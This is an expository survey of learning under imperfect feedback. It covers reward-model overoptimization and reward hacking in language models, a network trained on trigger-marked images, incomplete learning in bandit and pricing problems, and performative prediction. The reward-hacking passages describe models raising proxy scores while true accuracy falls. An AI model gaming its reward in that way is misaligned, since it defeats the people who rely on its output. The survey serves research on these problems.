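Zhang and colleagues kept only runs with the error, so 19 out of 19 doesn't measure how well anyone could find an unknown error. The failure of the random observations isn't very informative either, because ten points scattered over five dimensions will rarely land in a narrow region. The five targeted observations worked because the experimenters already knew where to look, and they say they offer no general method for discovering unknown errors.

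They ran a similar test on the network trained with marked cars. Adding the mark to photographs of other things changed 34% of its predictions, compared with 1% for a network that had never trained on marked images. They then trained it further on a sample of ordinary training data and 50 extra images, about half of which were marked photographs of other things with correct labels. This cut the figure to 10%, while training with the same images without the mark cut it only to about 25%.

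### Learned reward models

In practice, the guiding signal is often a model that has errors. Developers of language models commonly ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict their choices, and adjust the language model to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and it learns from a limited number of comparisons.

A proxy that looks good at first can fail under optimization. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a system gives one of three answers, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it ranks the two common answers in the right order but scores the rare, worst answer highest.

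Suppose we draw n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, a method called best-of-n. The average quality rises from 0.74 for n = 1 to 0.84 for n = 4, because the good answer usually beats the mediocre one. But it drops to 0.73 for n = 20 and 0.47 for n = 100, because a large sample usually contains the bad answer. The average proxy score rises the whole time, from 0.55 to 0.64.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect on language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices and then optimized language models against the proxies. Their measure of distance, d, is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model, which measures how much the probabilities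 of different answers have changed. The gold score R, measured relative to the starting model, closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores.

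They also show that simple noise can't explain the decline. If the true scores follow a bell curve and the proxy equals the true score plus independent bell-curve noise, optimizing the proxy always raises the true score, though by less than it raises the proxy. A decline requires noise of a different shape or errors that depend on the answer.

A common safeguard is to penalize distance from the starting model. In these experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. The gold score levelled off sooner, but it was no higher at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

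### How far a proxy can be optimized

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple formula for how these curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain in true score grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They argue that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and that the best of 2M draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. By this rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the possible gain by about 40%. The KL divergence that developers can safely allow also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

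In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied the comparisons, and the formula fitted the peak scores very well. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but both forms imply steeply diminishing returns. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing answers. They used no human judges and did not train the language model further.

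In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the same rise and fall in a model trained on medical questions, with a cheap language model grading each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one graded the model on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 percentage points from its peak. Late in training, the reward on the training questions averaged 98% in the medical run and 95% in the science run, so by that measure the models had almost nothing left to improve. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias couldn't make its score fall while the training judge's score rose.

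To counter this, Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut would always work. In the science run, ignoring about half of the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points, which was still most of the original decline.

The damage can be much larger. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points while its proxy reward rose. It got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

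An imperfect proxy doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every score, which doesn't change the choices best-of-n makes. Hopper's constant penalty is different because it adds up over episodes of different lengths. Better scoring rules can also extend the useful range of n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls as n grows under ordinary best-of-n, but keeps improving under a more pessimistic rule.

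For several ways of selecting among answers, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the average true score has at most one peak, and offers a method for stopping there. The method needs a sample of true scores because the proxy's scores don't show where the peak is. Even with true scores, waiting for the average to fall can miss a problem. In *CriticHack* (2026), a robot's success rate kept rising under optimization while one specific kind of failure became more common.

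## Can a learner's own choices keep it from discovering its mistake?

A learner that receives accurate feedback can still settle on a wrong answer if its own choices determine which feedback it receives. Suppose a gambler has two slot machines. Machine A pays $1 on 60% of plays and machine B on 50%, but he doesn't know this. He tries each once, then always plays the one with the higher average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, A pays nothing on its first play and B pays. A's average is then 0, and B's can never fall to 0 because B has already paid once, so he never plays A again.

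His estimate for B approaches the correct value of 50 cents, but his estimate for A stays at zero because only playing A could change it. If he had overrated A instead, he would have played it and discovered his mistake.

The gambler estimates the payouts, acts as if the estimates were exact, and repeats. Engineers call this estimate-then-optimise rule certainty equivalence. Incomplete learning occurs when the estimates settle on a wrong value because the learner's actions no longer produce informative data.

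A gambler who plans ahead can also end up on the wrong machine. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, trace the term "incomplete learning" to the economist Michael Rothschild, who showed in 1974 that if future winnings count for less than present ones, even the best possible strategy can fail to identify the better machine. Once another test costs more than the gambler expects to gain from it, he is right to stop testing given what he knows, even if he has settled on the worse machine.

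### A price that reveals nothing

Suppose a seller with no production costs knows that average sales at price p are either 20 − 3p or 8 − 0.6p. At a price of 5, both formulas give sales of 5. He puts probability 1/6 on the first formula and 5/6 on the second, so he expects to sell

(1/6)(20 − 3p) + (5/6)(8 − 0.6p) = 10 − p.

Expected revenue is p(10 − p), which is highest at p = 5. He charges 5 and sells about 5 units. If the random variation in sales is the same under both formulas, sales at this price give him no evidence for one over the other. His probabilities stay at 1/6 and 5/6, so he charges 5 again.

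At a price of 5, he earns 25 a period. If the first formula is true, the best price is 3.33, which would earn 33.3. If the second is true, the best price is 6.67, which would earn 26.7. The price of 5 is therefore wrong in both cases, but his sales always match his forecast.

The seller can also get stuck when starting with other probabilities. In *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, Keskin and Zeevi (2014) report a theorem they proved with Michael Harrison in 2012 for a seller who doesn't know which of two demand curves is correct. Under mild conditions, including that the curves predict the same demand at only one price, the seller's price converges either to that price or to the true optimum, each with positive probability.

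There is some evidence that real sellers behave like this. The 2014 paper cites a consulting firm's finding that pricing executives rarely experiment, and notes that banks often keep the interest rate on a type of consumer loan fixed for long periods. Such a bank knows very well how customers respond to that rate but may know little about other rates. This doesn't show that the banks' rates are wrong, only that their data couldn't reveal it if they were. (Police records have a similar gap, since officers mostly record crime where they patrol.)

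### Why the wrong estimate attracts

Researchers took some time to accept that estimate-then-optimise could fail in this way. In 1976, Anderson and Taylor simulated a rule that repeatedly fits a straight line by least squares and chooses the action that looks best, and they conjectured that its estimates converge to the truth. Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979 that adaptive rules for controlling systems with finitely many states may never identify the unknown parameter. Lai and Robbins disproved Anderson and Taylor's conjecture in 1982 with an example in which the actions get stuck at the edge of the permitted range. Den Boer and Zwart proved a similar result for pricing in 2014.

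Lai and Robbins's example limits the learner's actions, but Keskin and Zeevi showed in 2017 that the same problem can occur without any limits. In their model, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses a number x and observes y = θx + noise, where θ is unknown. In one of their applications, a physician knows the average response to a standard dose, x is the difference between the dose given and the standard dose, and θ measures how strongly patients respond to that difference.

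After each observation, the physician estimates θ by least squares from all the data so far and chooses the next x as if the estimate were exact. In the main example, the rule is x = estimate − 1, the true θ is 2.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. If the estimate is 1, then x = 0 and the patient gets the standard dose. The patient's response then contains no information about θ, so the estimate stays at 1.

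An estimate near 1 also tends to get closer to 1. If J is the sum of the squares of all the x values so far, the least-squares formula gives

next x = x + x · noise/J + x² · (θ − estimate)/J.

The last term pulls the estimate towards the truth, but it shrinks with the square of x, while the noise term shrinks only with x. At x = 0.01 and J = 5, the pull is about 0.00003 and a typical noise term is 0.006, about 200 times larger. The noise then multiplies x by a random factor such as 1.6 or 0.4. Multiplying by both leaves x at 64% of its earlier size, so over many steps x tends to zero and the estimate tends to 1. As the physician varies the dose less, the data get worse, which in turn keeps the dose from varying.

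Keskin and Zeevi proved that this happens with positive probability, and that the only other possible outcome is convergence to the true value. In 2,000 simulated runs, 20% of the estimates settled at 1, and the same 20% were still there after 30,000 periods. The estimates settle in either case, so the physician can't tell from their settling whether they have reached the true value.

Limits can even help. If the physician knows that θ is at least 1.5 and restricts the estimate accordingly, x never falls below 0.5, and the estimate converges to the truth with probability 1. The trap is harder to avoid with two unknowns, as when a seller must estimate both the level and slope of demand. The uninformative price is then the average of all past prices, so it changes over time. In simulations, the prices got stuck at many different values.

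### When the world changes

A change in θ doesn't always disturb a wrong estimate and restart the learning. Keskin and Zeevi tested this by moving the true value slowly back and forth between 2.5 and 4.5. In 20% of runs, the estimate still settled at 1. When the dose x is close to zero, θx is close to zero whatever θ is, so the physician can't see the change. Varying the dose would have revealed θ.

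When θ followed a random walk, about 45% of runs got stuck, because the true value kept wandering back towards 1, where estimates are most likely to get stuck. Only a steady movement away from 1 helped. When θ rose slowly from about 3.4 to 9.6 over 10,000 periods, more than 96% of runs tracked it, because the growing response became easier to distinguish from the noise.

### Exploration and its price

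The usual remedy is exploration, which means choosing some actions partly for what they reveal. Control engineers have studied the conflict between learning and performing since at least 1960, when Feldbaum introduced "dual control". He argued that a controller has to probe an uncertain system as well as act cautiously, and that too much of either harms the other (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021, *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*). The field's condition for learning the true parameters, "persistent excitation", is that the inputs keep varying enough to reveal them.

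The seller charging 5 could test a price of 4 for ten periods. The first formula predicts average sales of 8 at that price, and the second predicts 5.6. If sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2, ten periods are enough to pick the right formula about 97% of the time. If the first formula is true, the test raises average revenue from 25 to 32 a period. If the second is true, the test costs 2.6 a period, or 26 in total, and moving to a price of 6.67 afterwards recovers that in about 16 periods. But the seller currently expects to earn 24 at a price of 4 and 25 at a price of 5, so a seller who maximizes expected revenue period by period never runs the test.

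Exploration can follow a fixed schedule, as Robbins proposed in 1952, or happen at random with a small probability. Den Boer and Zwart's method forbids prices too close to the uninformative one. In 2014, Keskin and Zeevi worked out the smallest loss any such method can achieve, compared with a seller who knows the demand line. If the seller knows only that demand is a straight line, this minimum loss over T periods grows in proportion to √T. Going from 10,000 periods to 1,000,000 multiplies it by 10, whereas the loss of a seller stuck at a wrong price is multiplied by 100. If the seller already knows average demand at one price, the minimum loss grows only with log T, so the same increase in periods raises it by half.

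Another method is to be optimistic about options with little data. The learner adds a bonus to each option's average and chooses the highest total. In one common version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of plays and n is the number on that machine. Suppose the gambler loses on A, wins on B, and then loses on B. A's total is slightly lower than B's, so he plays B again. Whether he wins or loses, A's total is then higher, so he returns to A on the fifth play. However, he can never entirely stop playing the worse machine, although he plays it less and less often.

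In posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, the learner draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. Mohammadi (2026), in *Learning to bid and bundle*, tested this on a simulated online florist who bids for search advertising. A florist who stops bidding still gets some visitors but learns nothing about how many more a bid would bring. When the florist started with only a 2% belief that bidding would bring enough clicks, estimate-then-optimise never bid and lost more than half of the attainable revenue every season. Drawing one hypothesis per season led to a first bid after 50 seasons on average, as expected from a 2% chance, while drawing one every period reduced the average to three seasons.

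Exploration can increase losses in some markets. In Mohammadi's strong market, estimate-then-optimise kept bidding anyway and lost $11 over 500 seasons, while sampling every period lost $25. Averaged over all the simulated markets, however, estimate-then-optimise lost $74.0 and sampling lost $33.6. A florist doesn't know beforehand which market it is in, so sampling is the safer choice, at least if real markets resemble the simulated ones.

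### Learning without experiments

Keskin and Zeevi also propose a remedy that always chooses the action that looks best. The physician keeps x fixed for a number of patients, then estimates θ from those patients alone. The number of patients is proportional to 1/x², multiplied by a slowly growing logarithm. When x is close to zero, each patient reveals little about θ, but the larger number of patients exactly makes up for this. With the settings used in the simulations, each new estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, whatever x is. More than 95% of runs ended within 5% of the true value.

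The guarantee holds in the long run, but that is too long for some learners. Near the right dose, the rule requires about 1,000 patients between updates by the end of a 10,000-period run. If an unlucky estimate gave x = 0.1, the rule would require more than 300,000, nearly all of them given a poor dose.

### Beliefs that fit everything the learner sees

The gambler who has abandoned A is in a self-confirming equilibrium, as the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine called it in 1993. Each participant chooses what seems best, and their beliefs are correct about everything their choices lead them to observe but may be wrong about the rest. Participants believe they wouldn't gain by changing their own choice alone, which is true in a Nash equilibrium but may be false here. The gambler is right about B, and nothing he sees contradicts his belief about A. With several sellers, what each observes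 also depends on the others' prices, which causes further problems.

In these examples, the truth was among the possibilities that the learner considered, so better data would have been enough. If the learner's model is misspecified, meaning no values of its parameters can represent the truth, even unlimited data may not help. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when the data don't depend on the learner's actions, Bayesian beliefs eventually concentrate on the available hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence. Suppose someone believes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 90% of the time, and it is actually fair. The 20% hypothesis is closer, so after enough flips they become practically certain of it.

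More cautious updating can improve the forecast. In *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) study a learner who moves only a fraction of the way from the old belief to the Bayesian one, and the fraction shrinks as data accumulate. They prove that this learner's forecasts converge to the best mixture of the hypotheses. With the coin, the learner ends up giving weight 4/7 to 20% and 3/7 to 90%, and so correctly predicts heads half the time. But the learner reacts slowly to new data and still believes in two false hypotheses. The method also doesn't help the seller at 5, whose Bayesian update leaves the belief unchanged.

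When a learner's actions affect its data, the hypothesis that fits the data best depends on what the learner does. Esponda and Pouzo introduced Berk-Nash equilibrium for this case in 2016. In this equilibrium, the learner's action is best given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the closest available fit to the data that the action produces.

For example, suppose average demand is 15 − p, but the seller is certain that each extra dollar on the price loses only half a sale. He estimates only the intercept, ω, in ω − p/2, so the price he thinks will earn the most is ω. At a price of 8 he sells 7, concludes that ω is 7 + 4 = 11, and charges 11. He then sells 4, lowers his estimate and price to 9.5, sells 5.5, and raises them to 10.25. The price settles at 10, where he sells the 5 units he predicts and earns 50. The best price is 7.5, which would earn 56.25.

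The seller has enough data to see that the slope he assumes is wrong. His records show sales of 7 at a price of 8 and 4 at a price of 11, so he loses one sale for each dollar he adds to the price. His procedure can't use this evidence because it never estimates the slope.

### Beliefs that never settle

A misspecified model can also prevent convergence. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, give a complete classification for posterior sampling with two actions and two hypotheses, and apply it to this kind of pricing problem. To illustrate it, suppose that the seller considers only ω = 12 and ω = 8. The high hypothesis recommends a price of 12 and predicts sales of 6 at that price and 8 at a price of 8. The low one recommends 8 and predicts sales of 2 and 4. He charges the price recommended by whichever hypothesis he draws. The result depends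 on the true demand:

| True demand | Sales at 12 | Sales at 8 | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 − p/4 | 4.5, closer to the high hypothesis | 5.5, closer to the low hypothesis | Settles on 12, earning 54, or on 8, earning 44 |
| 17 − p | 5, closer to the high hypothesis | 9, closer to the high hypothesis | Settles on 12, earning 60, though 8 would earn 72 |
| 15 − p | 3, closer to the low hypothesis | 7, closer to the high hypothesis | Never settles, earning 46 on average, though 8 would earn 56 |

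In the first row, charging either price produces evidence for the hypothesis under which that price is best, so the price the seller settles on depends on luck in the early sales. In the second, he settles on the hypothesis that fits the sales better at both prices, but the price he then charges isn't necessarily the more profitable one. In the third, charging either price produces evidence against the hypothesis under which that price is best. Whenever he becomes confident in one hypothesis, the sales shift his belief towards the other, and he charges each price half the time.

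Posterior sampling helped Mohammadi's florist, whose hypotheses included the truth, but it can't help this seller, who tries both prices forever in the last row and learns nothing lasting from either. Nyarko had already described a monopolist who cycles forever in a 1991 paper. Dai and colleagues add the exact conditions for such cycling when there are two hypotheses, and they prove that the seller's beliefs follow a stable long-run distribution even though they never converge. Their results for larger sets of hypotheses are only partial, but suggest that cycling among all the hypotheses becomes less likely as the set grows.

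### Right control from a wrong estimate

Estimate-then-optimise can also find the right action while its estimates are wrong. The best-known case is the self-tuning regulator, a controller that keeps re-estimating a model of the machine it controls. Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, gives a simple example. Let y be the deviation of some quantity from its target, such as the moisture of paper coming off a machine, and let u be the adjustment. The machine follows

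y(t + 1) + a·y(t) = b·u(t) + e(t + 1) + c·e(t),

where e is random noise and a, b and c are constants. The aim is to make the variance of y as small as possible. The regulator works with a simpler model, y(t + 1) + a·y(t) = u(t) + noise, which ignores b and the effect of earlier noise. At each step it estimates a by least squares and sets u(t) to that estimate times y(t).

When a = −0.5, b = 1 and c = 0.3, the estimate converges to −0.8, which is wrong. But the best possible control is u = ((a − c)/b)·y, which is also −0.8·y, so the error in the estimate exactly offsets what the model leaves out. With this control, each deviation consists only of new, unpredictable noise. If the regulator used the true value of a instead, the variance would be 9% higher.

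This works because the least-squares condition requires successive deviations to be uncorrelated once the estimate stops changing, so the last deviation no longer helps to predict the next. In Åström's example, only two values of the estimate satisfy this condition. One makes the system unstable and the other gives the best control, so if the estimate converges and the system is stable, the control is the best one. The seller's fixed point at 10 requires only that sales match his prediction at the price he charges, which doesn't guarantee that the price maximizes his profit.

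Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, proved this for a general class of linear systems and called it "somewhat surprising since the least squares estimate is biased". Their theorem assumes that the estimates converge, and Lennart Ljung later constructed examples in which they don't. But Rootzén and Sternby (1984), in *Consistency in Least Squares Estimation*, proved convergence to the desired control for a class of self-tuning regulators. By 1975, these regulators were controlling paper machines and an ore crusher, and one had steered a supertanker for more than a year.

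The estimate is reliable only for the task it was learned on. Suppose a single disturbance pushes y to 10, and an engineer wants to know how much of the deviation will remain after five steps with the control switched off. The regulator's estimate of −0.8 gives 3.3, but the true average is 0.5.

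## Does retraining on data that a model has influenced lead to a good model?

The gambler's choices determined which machine he learned about but didn't change how often either machine paid out. Predictions about people often do change the outcome. If a bank expects an applicant to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, the rate makes a default more likely. If a navigation service reports that a road is clear, drivers fill it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Companies usually cope with them by repeated retraining, which means fitting a new model to the latest data, using it for a while, and starting again.

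The problem is older than machine learning. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, then at least one forecast is exactly right, because a forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low.

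A model that retraining leaves unchanged may still make larger errors than another model would. A forecast with no error would be the best possible, but a model that predicts the behaviour of many people always makes some errors.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears when a model with parameters θ is in use. If L(θ, D) is the model's average loss on data from D, there are two ways for θ to be the best:

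performatively stable: L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ)) for every other model θ′

performatively optimal: L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ′)) for every other model θ′

A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so it is a fixed point of retraining. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce.

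*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) analyses problems in which the model is a single number that affects both the average and the spread of the outcome. Suppose, for example, that a bus company publishes a forecast θ of how many minutes late its buses will run. Drivers take the timetable less seriously when the forecast delay is longer, so the delays have a mean of 1 + 0.5θ and a standard deviation of 1 + θ. The loss is half the squared difference between the forecast and the delay.

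The forecast that best fits a set of delays is their average, so retraining replaces a forecast θ with 1 + 0.5θ. Starting from 0, retraining gives forecasts of 1, 1.5 and 1.75, which converge to 2.

| Forecast | Mean delay | Standard deviation | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 1.75 | 1.875 | 2.75 | 3.8 |
| 2 (stable) | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
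| −0.4 (optimal) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Each new forecast fits the latest delays as well as possible, yet has a higher loss than the forecast it replaces. The company would have done better to keep its first forecast. The optimum is −0.4, a forecast that buses will run slightly early.

Kabra and Patel's formula gives the same result. If θ changes the mean at a rate μ < 1 and the standard deviation at a rate σ, the loss at the stable point exceeds the lowest loss by σ²/(1 − μ)² times the lowest loss. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, this factor is 4, so the excess is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, or 4.5 − 0.9.

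The stable forecast has one advantage over the optimal one, which is 1.2 minutes too low on average: it is right on average. The optimal forecast has a lower loss only because it makes the buses much more regular. A company that wants to tell passengers the true average delay should publish the stable forecast of 2 minutes.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem uses three quantities:

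- The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change with the model. If two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions here is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, can change when a data point moves by one unit.
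- The strong convexity γ is the least upward curvature of the loss as a function of θ.

If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one performatively stable model, and retraining converges to it from any start.

To see why, take two deployed models a distance d apart. Their data are at most εd apart, so at any candidate model, the gradients of the average loss on the two datasets differ by at most βεd. Since the loss curves upwards by at least γ, the two minima, which are the retrained models, are at most βεd/γ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. When this factor is below 1, retraining is a contraction and Banach's theorem applies.

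The bus forecasts satisfy these conditions. For this loss, β and γ are both 1, and ε is about 0.90 if the delays follow a bell curve. Retraining therefore converges, as the theorem predicts, but it ends with five times the lowest possible loss.

Retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions fails. Suppose the loss is y·θ, where the model's parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ for some positive ε. This loss is convex but has no curvature. When θ is 1, the outcome is ε, and the loss is minimized by changing θ to −1. The outcome is then −ε, and the loss is minimized by changing θ back to 1. Retraining repeats this cycle forever, however small ε is.

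Retraining can also alternate between models if people's behaviour changes abruptly. Suppose a navigation service publishes a congestion score between 0 and 1. If the score is ½ or more, drivers avoid the road and congestion is 0. If it is lower, they all take the road and congestion is 1. Retraining then makes the score alternate between 0 and 1, and no performatively stable score exists. With squared loss, the optimal score is ½, which is wrong by ½, while every other score is wrong by more. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such abrupt changes are common in practice, because decision-makers often act on whether a prediction exceeds a threshold.

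If each round of retraining uses a limited amount of data, the forecast may keep moving around the stable point. Suppose the forecast affected only the mean delay and the standard deviation stayed at 1. Kabra and Patel's formula implies that retraining on 100 buses at a time would typically leave the forecast about 0.12 minutes from the stable point, however many rounds the company ran. Using more data in each round, or making smaller changes over time, removes this error.

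### How far the stable model is from the best

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that every performatively stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every performatively optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves. Stable and optimal models are therefore close together if the model has little influence on the data.

They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same mathematics could describe two equally large groups of students, of whom 70% and 30% would pass an exam if forecasts had no effect. Suppose that a forecast above 50% encourages a group and raises its pass rate by a tenth of the forecast's distance from 50%, while a forecast below 50% lowers the rate in the same way. Retraining settles on forecasts of 72.2% and 27.8%, which match the resulting pass rates. These forecasts do almost as well as the optimal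 ones, 75% and 25%, which would reduce the average squared error only from 0.2006 to 0.2000.

In some problems the stable model is also the optimal one. Kabra and Patel prove this for a squared loss when the model shifts only the mean of the data and the shift is smaller than the change in the model. For example, if the standard deviation of the bus delays were always 1, the forecast of 2 would be both stable and optimal, because it would be right on average and no forecast could reduce the remaining variation. The student example is different because the pass rate also determines how much individual results vary. They vary most when the pass rate is 50% and hardly at all when it is near 0% or 100%.

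When the influence is stronger, retraining can converge to the worst model available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the loss is θ²/2 − θz for an outcome z. Suppose that θ ranges from −10 to 10 and that deploying θ makes the outcome 0.75θ. For a fixed z, the loss is lowest at θ = z, so retraining from θ = 8 gives 6, 4.5 and about 3.4, and converges to 0. But the loss after deployment is −θ²/4, which is highest at 0 and lowest at −10 and 10.

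This example meets the conditions for convergence, since ε = 0.75 is less than γ/β = 1. It also satisfies the distance bound, but the bound is useless here because it places the optimum within 15 of the stable point, and no permitted model is more than 10 away. For the bus forecasts, the bound doesn't give a number, because the rate at which squared loss changes grows without limit as delays get longer.

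Miller and colleagues also describe a case in which the average outcome always equals the model's prediction. Every model is then performatively stable, and retraining never changes it, just as applying the rule x → x never changes x. A prediction of 0 has the lowest loss, because outcomes vary less when the prediction is lower, but retraining never moves the model towards 0. Real predictions can also partly fulfil themselves, as when a student stops studying for an exam after hearing that she will probably do badly.

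### What current data can certify

A company can check whether its model is performatively stable using only the data it already has. It finds the model that best fits those data and checks whether the deployed model performs equally well on them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimality is much harder to check, because it requires comparing every model on the data that model would produce. Data collected while one model is deployed don't generally show how other models would perform if deployed.

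Suppose the bus company is publishing a forecast of 2 and an analyst proposes −0.4. On the current records, 2 has a loss of 4.5 and −0.4 has a loss of 7.4, so the company rejects the proposal. If it had published −0.4, the loss would have fallen to 0.9.

The same test would also make the company abandon the optimum. If it were already publishing −0.4, that forecast would have a loss of 0.9 on its records, while a forecast of 0.8 would have a loss of only 0.18. But after the company switched to 0.8, the buses would become less regular and the loss would rise to 1.8. Further retraining would then move the forecast back towards 2.

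Current data are more useful if the company knows a limit on the model's influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues that uses such a limit to rule out models without deploying them. A model's loss after deployment differs from its loss on current data by at most Lε times its distance from the currently deployed model. Suppose Lε is 0.1, the deployed model has a loss of 0.5, and an alternative at a distance of 1 has a loss of 0.8 on current data. The alternative's loss after deployment would be between 0.7 and 0.9, so the company can reject it. An alternative at the same distance with a loss of 0.55 could turn out better or worse than the deployed model, and the company would have to deploy it to find out.

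### Searching for the optimum

One way to look for the optimum is to deploy slightly different models, measure the loss of each, and move in the direction that lowers it. This works reliably if the loss after deployment is convex. Miller and colleagues prove that the loss is convex when ε is at most γ/(2β), provided that data from an intermediate model never cause a higher loss than the corresponding mixture of data from the two models on either side. This limit is half the one below which retraining is sure to converge. Between the two limits, retraining always converges, but in their worst-case example it converges to the model with the highest loss.

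Small experiments of this kind need a lot of data, so Miller and colleagues propose a method with two stages. The company first deploys a variety of models to estimate how the data depend on the model, then calculates which model would do best. The bus company could publish forecasts of 0 and 1 for long enough to learn that the mean delays are 1 and 1.5 and the standard deviations 1 and 2. If it assumes that the mean and standard deviation change linearly with the forecast, it can calculate that a forecast of −0.4 is optimal without publishing it.

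This is also estimate-then-optimise, but the first stage is designed to collect the informative data that the seller stuck at a price of 5 never had. For models that only shift the data, Miller and colleagues show that the amount of data needed grows roughly as d/Δ, where d is the number of parameters and Δ is the acceptable excess loss. For small experiments, it grows roughly as d²/Δ². With 10 parameters and an acceptable excess loss of 0.01, these expressions give 1,000 and 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors.

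They tested the methods on a credit-scoring simulator in which loan applicants change their financial details to get better scores. When applicants changed their details very little, both direct methods gave clearly more accurate models than retraining by gradient steps. The two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while the small experiments hadn't fully converged after a million. When applicants responded strongly, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, retraining quickly settled on a poor model, and the small experiments failed despite extensive tuning. However, the simulated applicants responded exactly as the two-stage method assumes. If real applicants respond differently, the calculated optimum will have an error that more data can't remove.

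Kabra and Patel suggest adding a penalty on large values of θ to the retraining step. If the standard deviation of the bus delays were 1 + 0.2θ, ordinary retraining would still settle at 2, with a loss 16% above the minimum. A penalty of 0.47·θ²/2 would move the fixed point to the optimum, 1.03. They acknowledge that choosing the right penalty requires a good estimate of how the forecast affects the data. The method also fails for some problems. With the original standard deviation of 1 + θ, their formula gives a negative penalty, −3·θ²/2, which rewards extreme forecasts so much that the retraining step has no best answer.

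### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower the loss after deployment. If φ is the current model and θ is its replacement, then

L(θ, D(θ)) = L(θ, D(φ)) + [L(θ, D(θ)) − L(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's loss on existing data, which ordinary learning reduces. The term in brackets is the change in loss from changing people's behaviour, which is called steering. When the bus company replaces 2 with −0.4, the first term is 7.4, much higher than the current loss of 4.5, but steering lowers the loss by 6.5.

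In this case, steering also helps the passengers, whose buses become more punctual and more regular. But the optimum can be bad for the people whose behaviour it changes. Suppose that forecasts shift the students' pass rates by a quarter of the forecast's distance from 50%, instead of a tenth. Retraining then settles on forecasts of 76.7% and 23.3%, which again match the pass rates. The optimal forecasts are 90% and 10%, which produce pass rates of 80% and 20%. The average squared error falls from 0.179 to 0.170, because results are easier to predict when a group's pass rate is closer to 0% or 100%. However, the weaker group's pass rate, which would be 30% without any influence from forecasts, falls to 23.3% at the stable point and 20% at the optimum.

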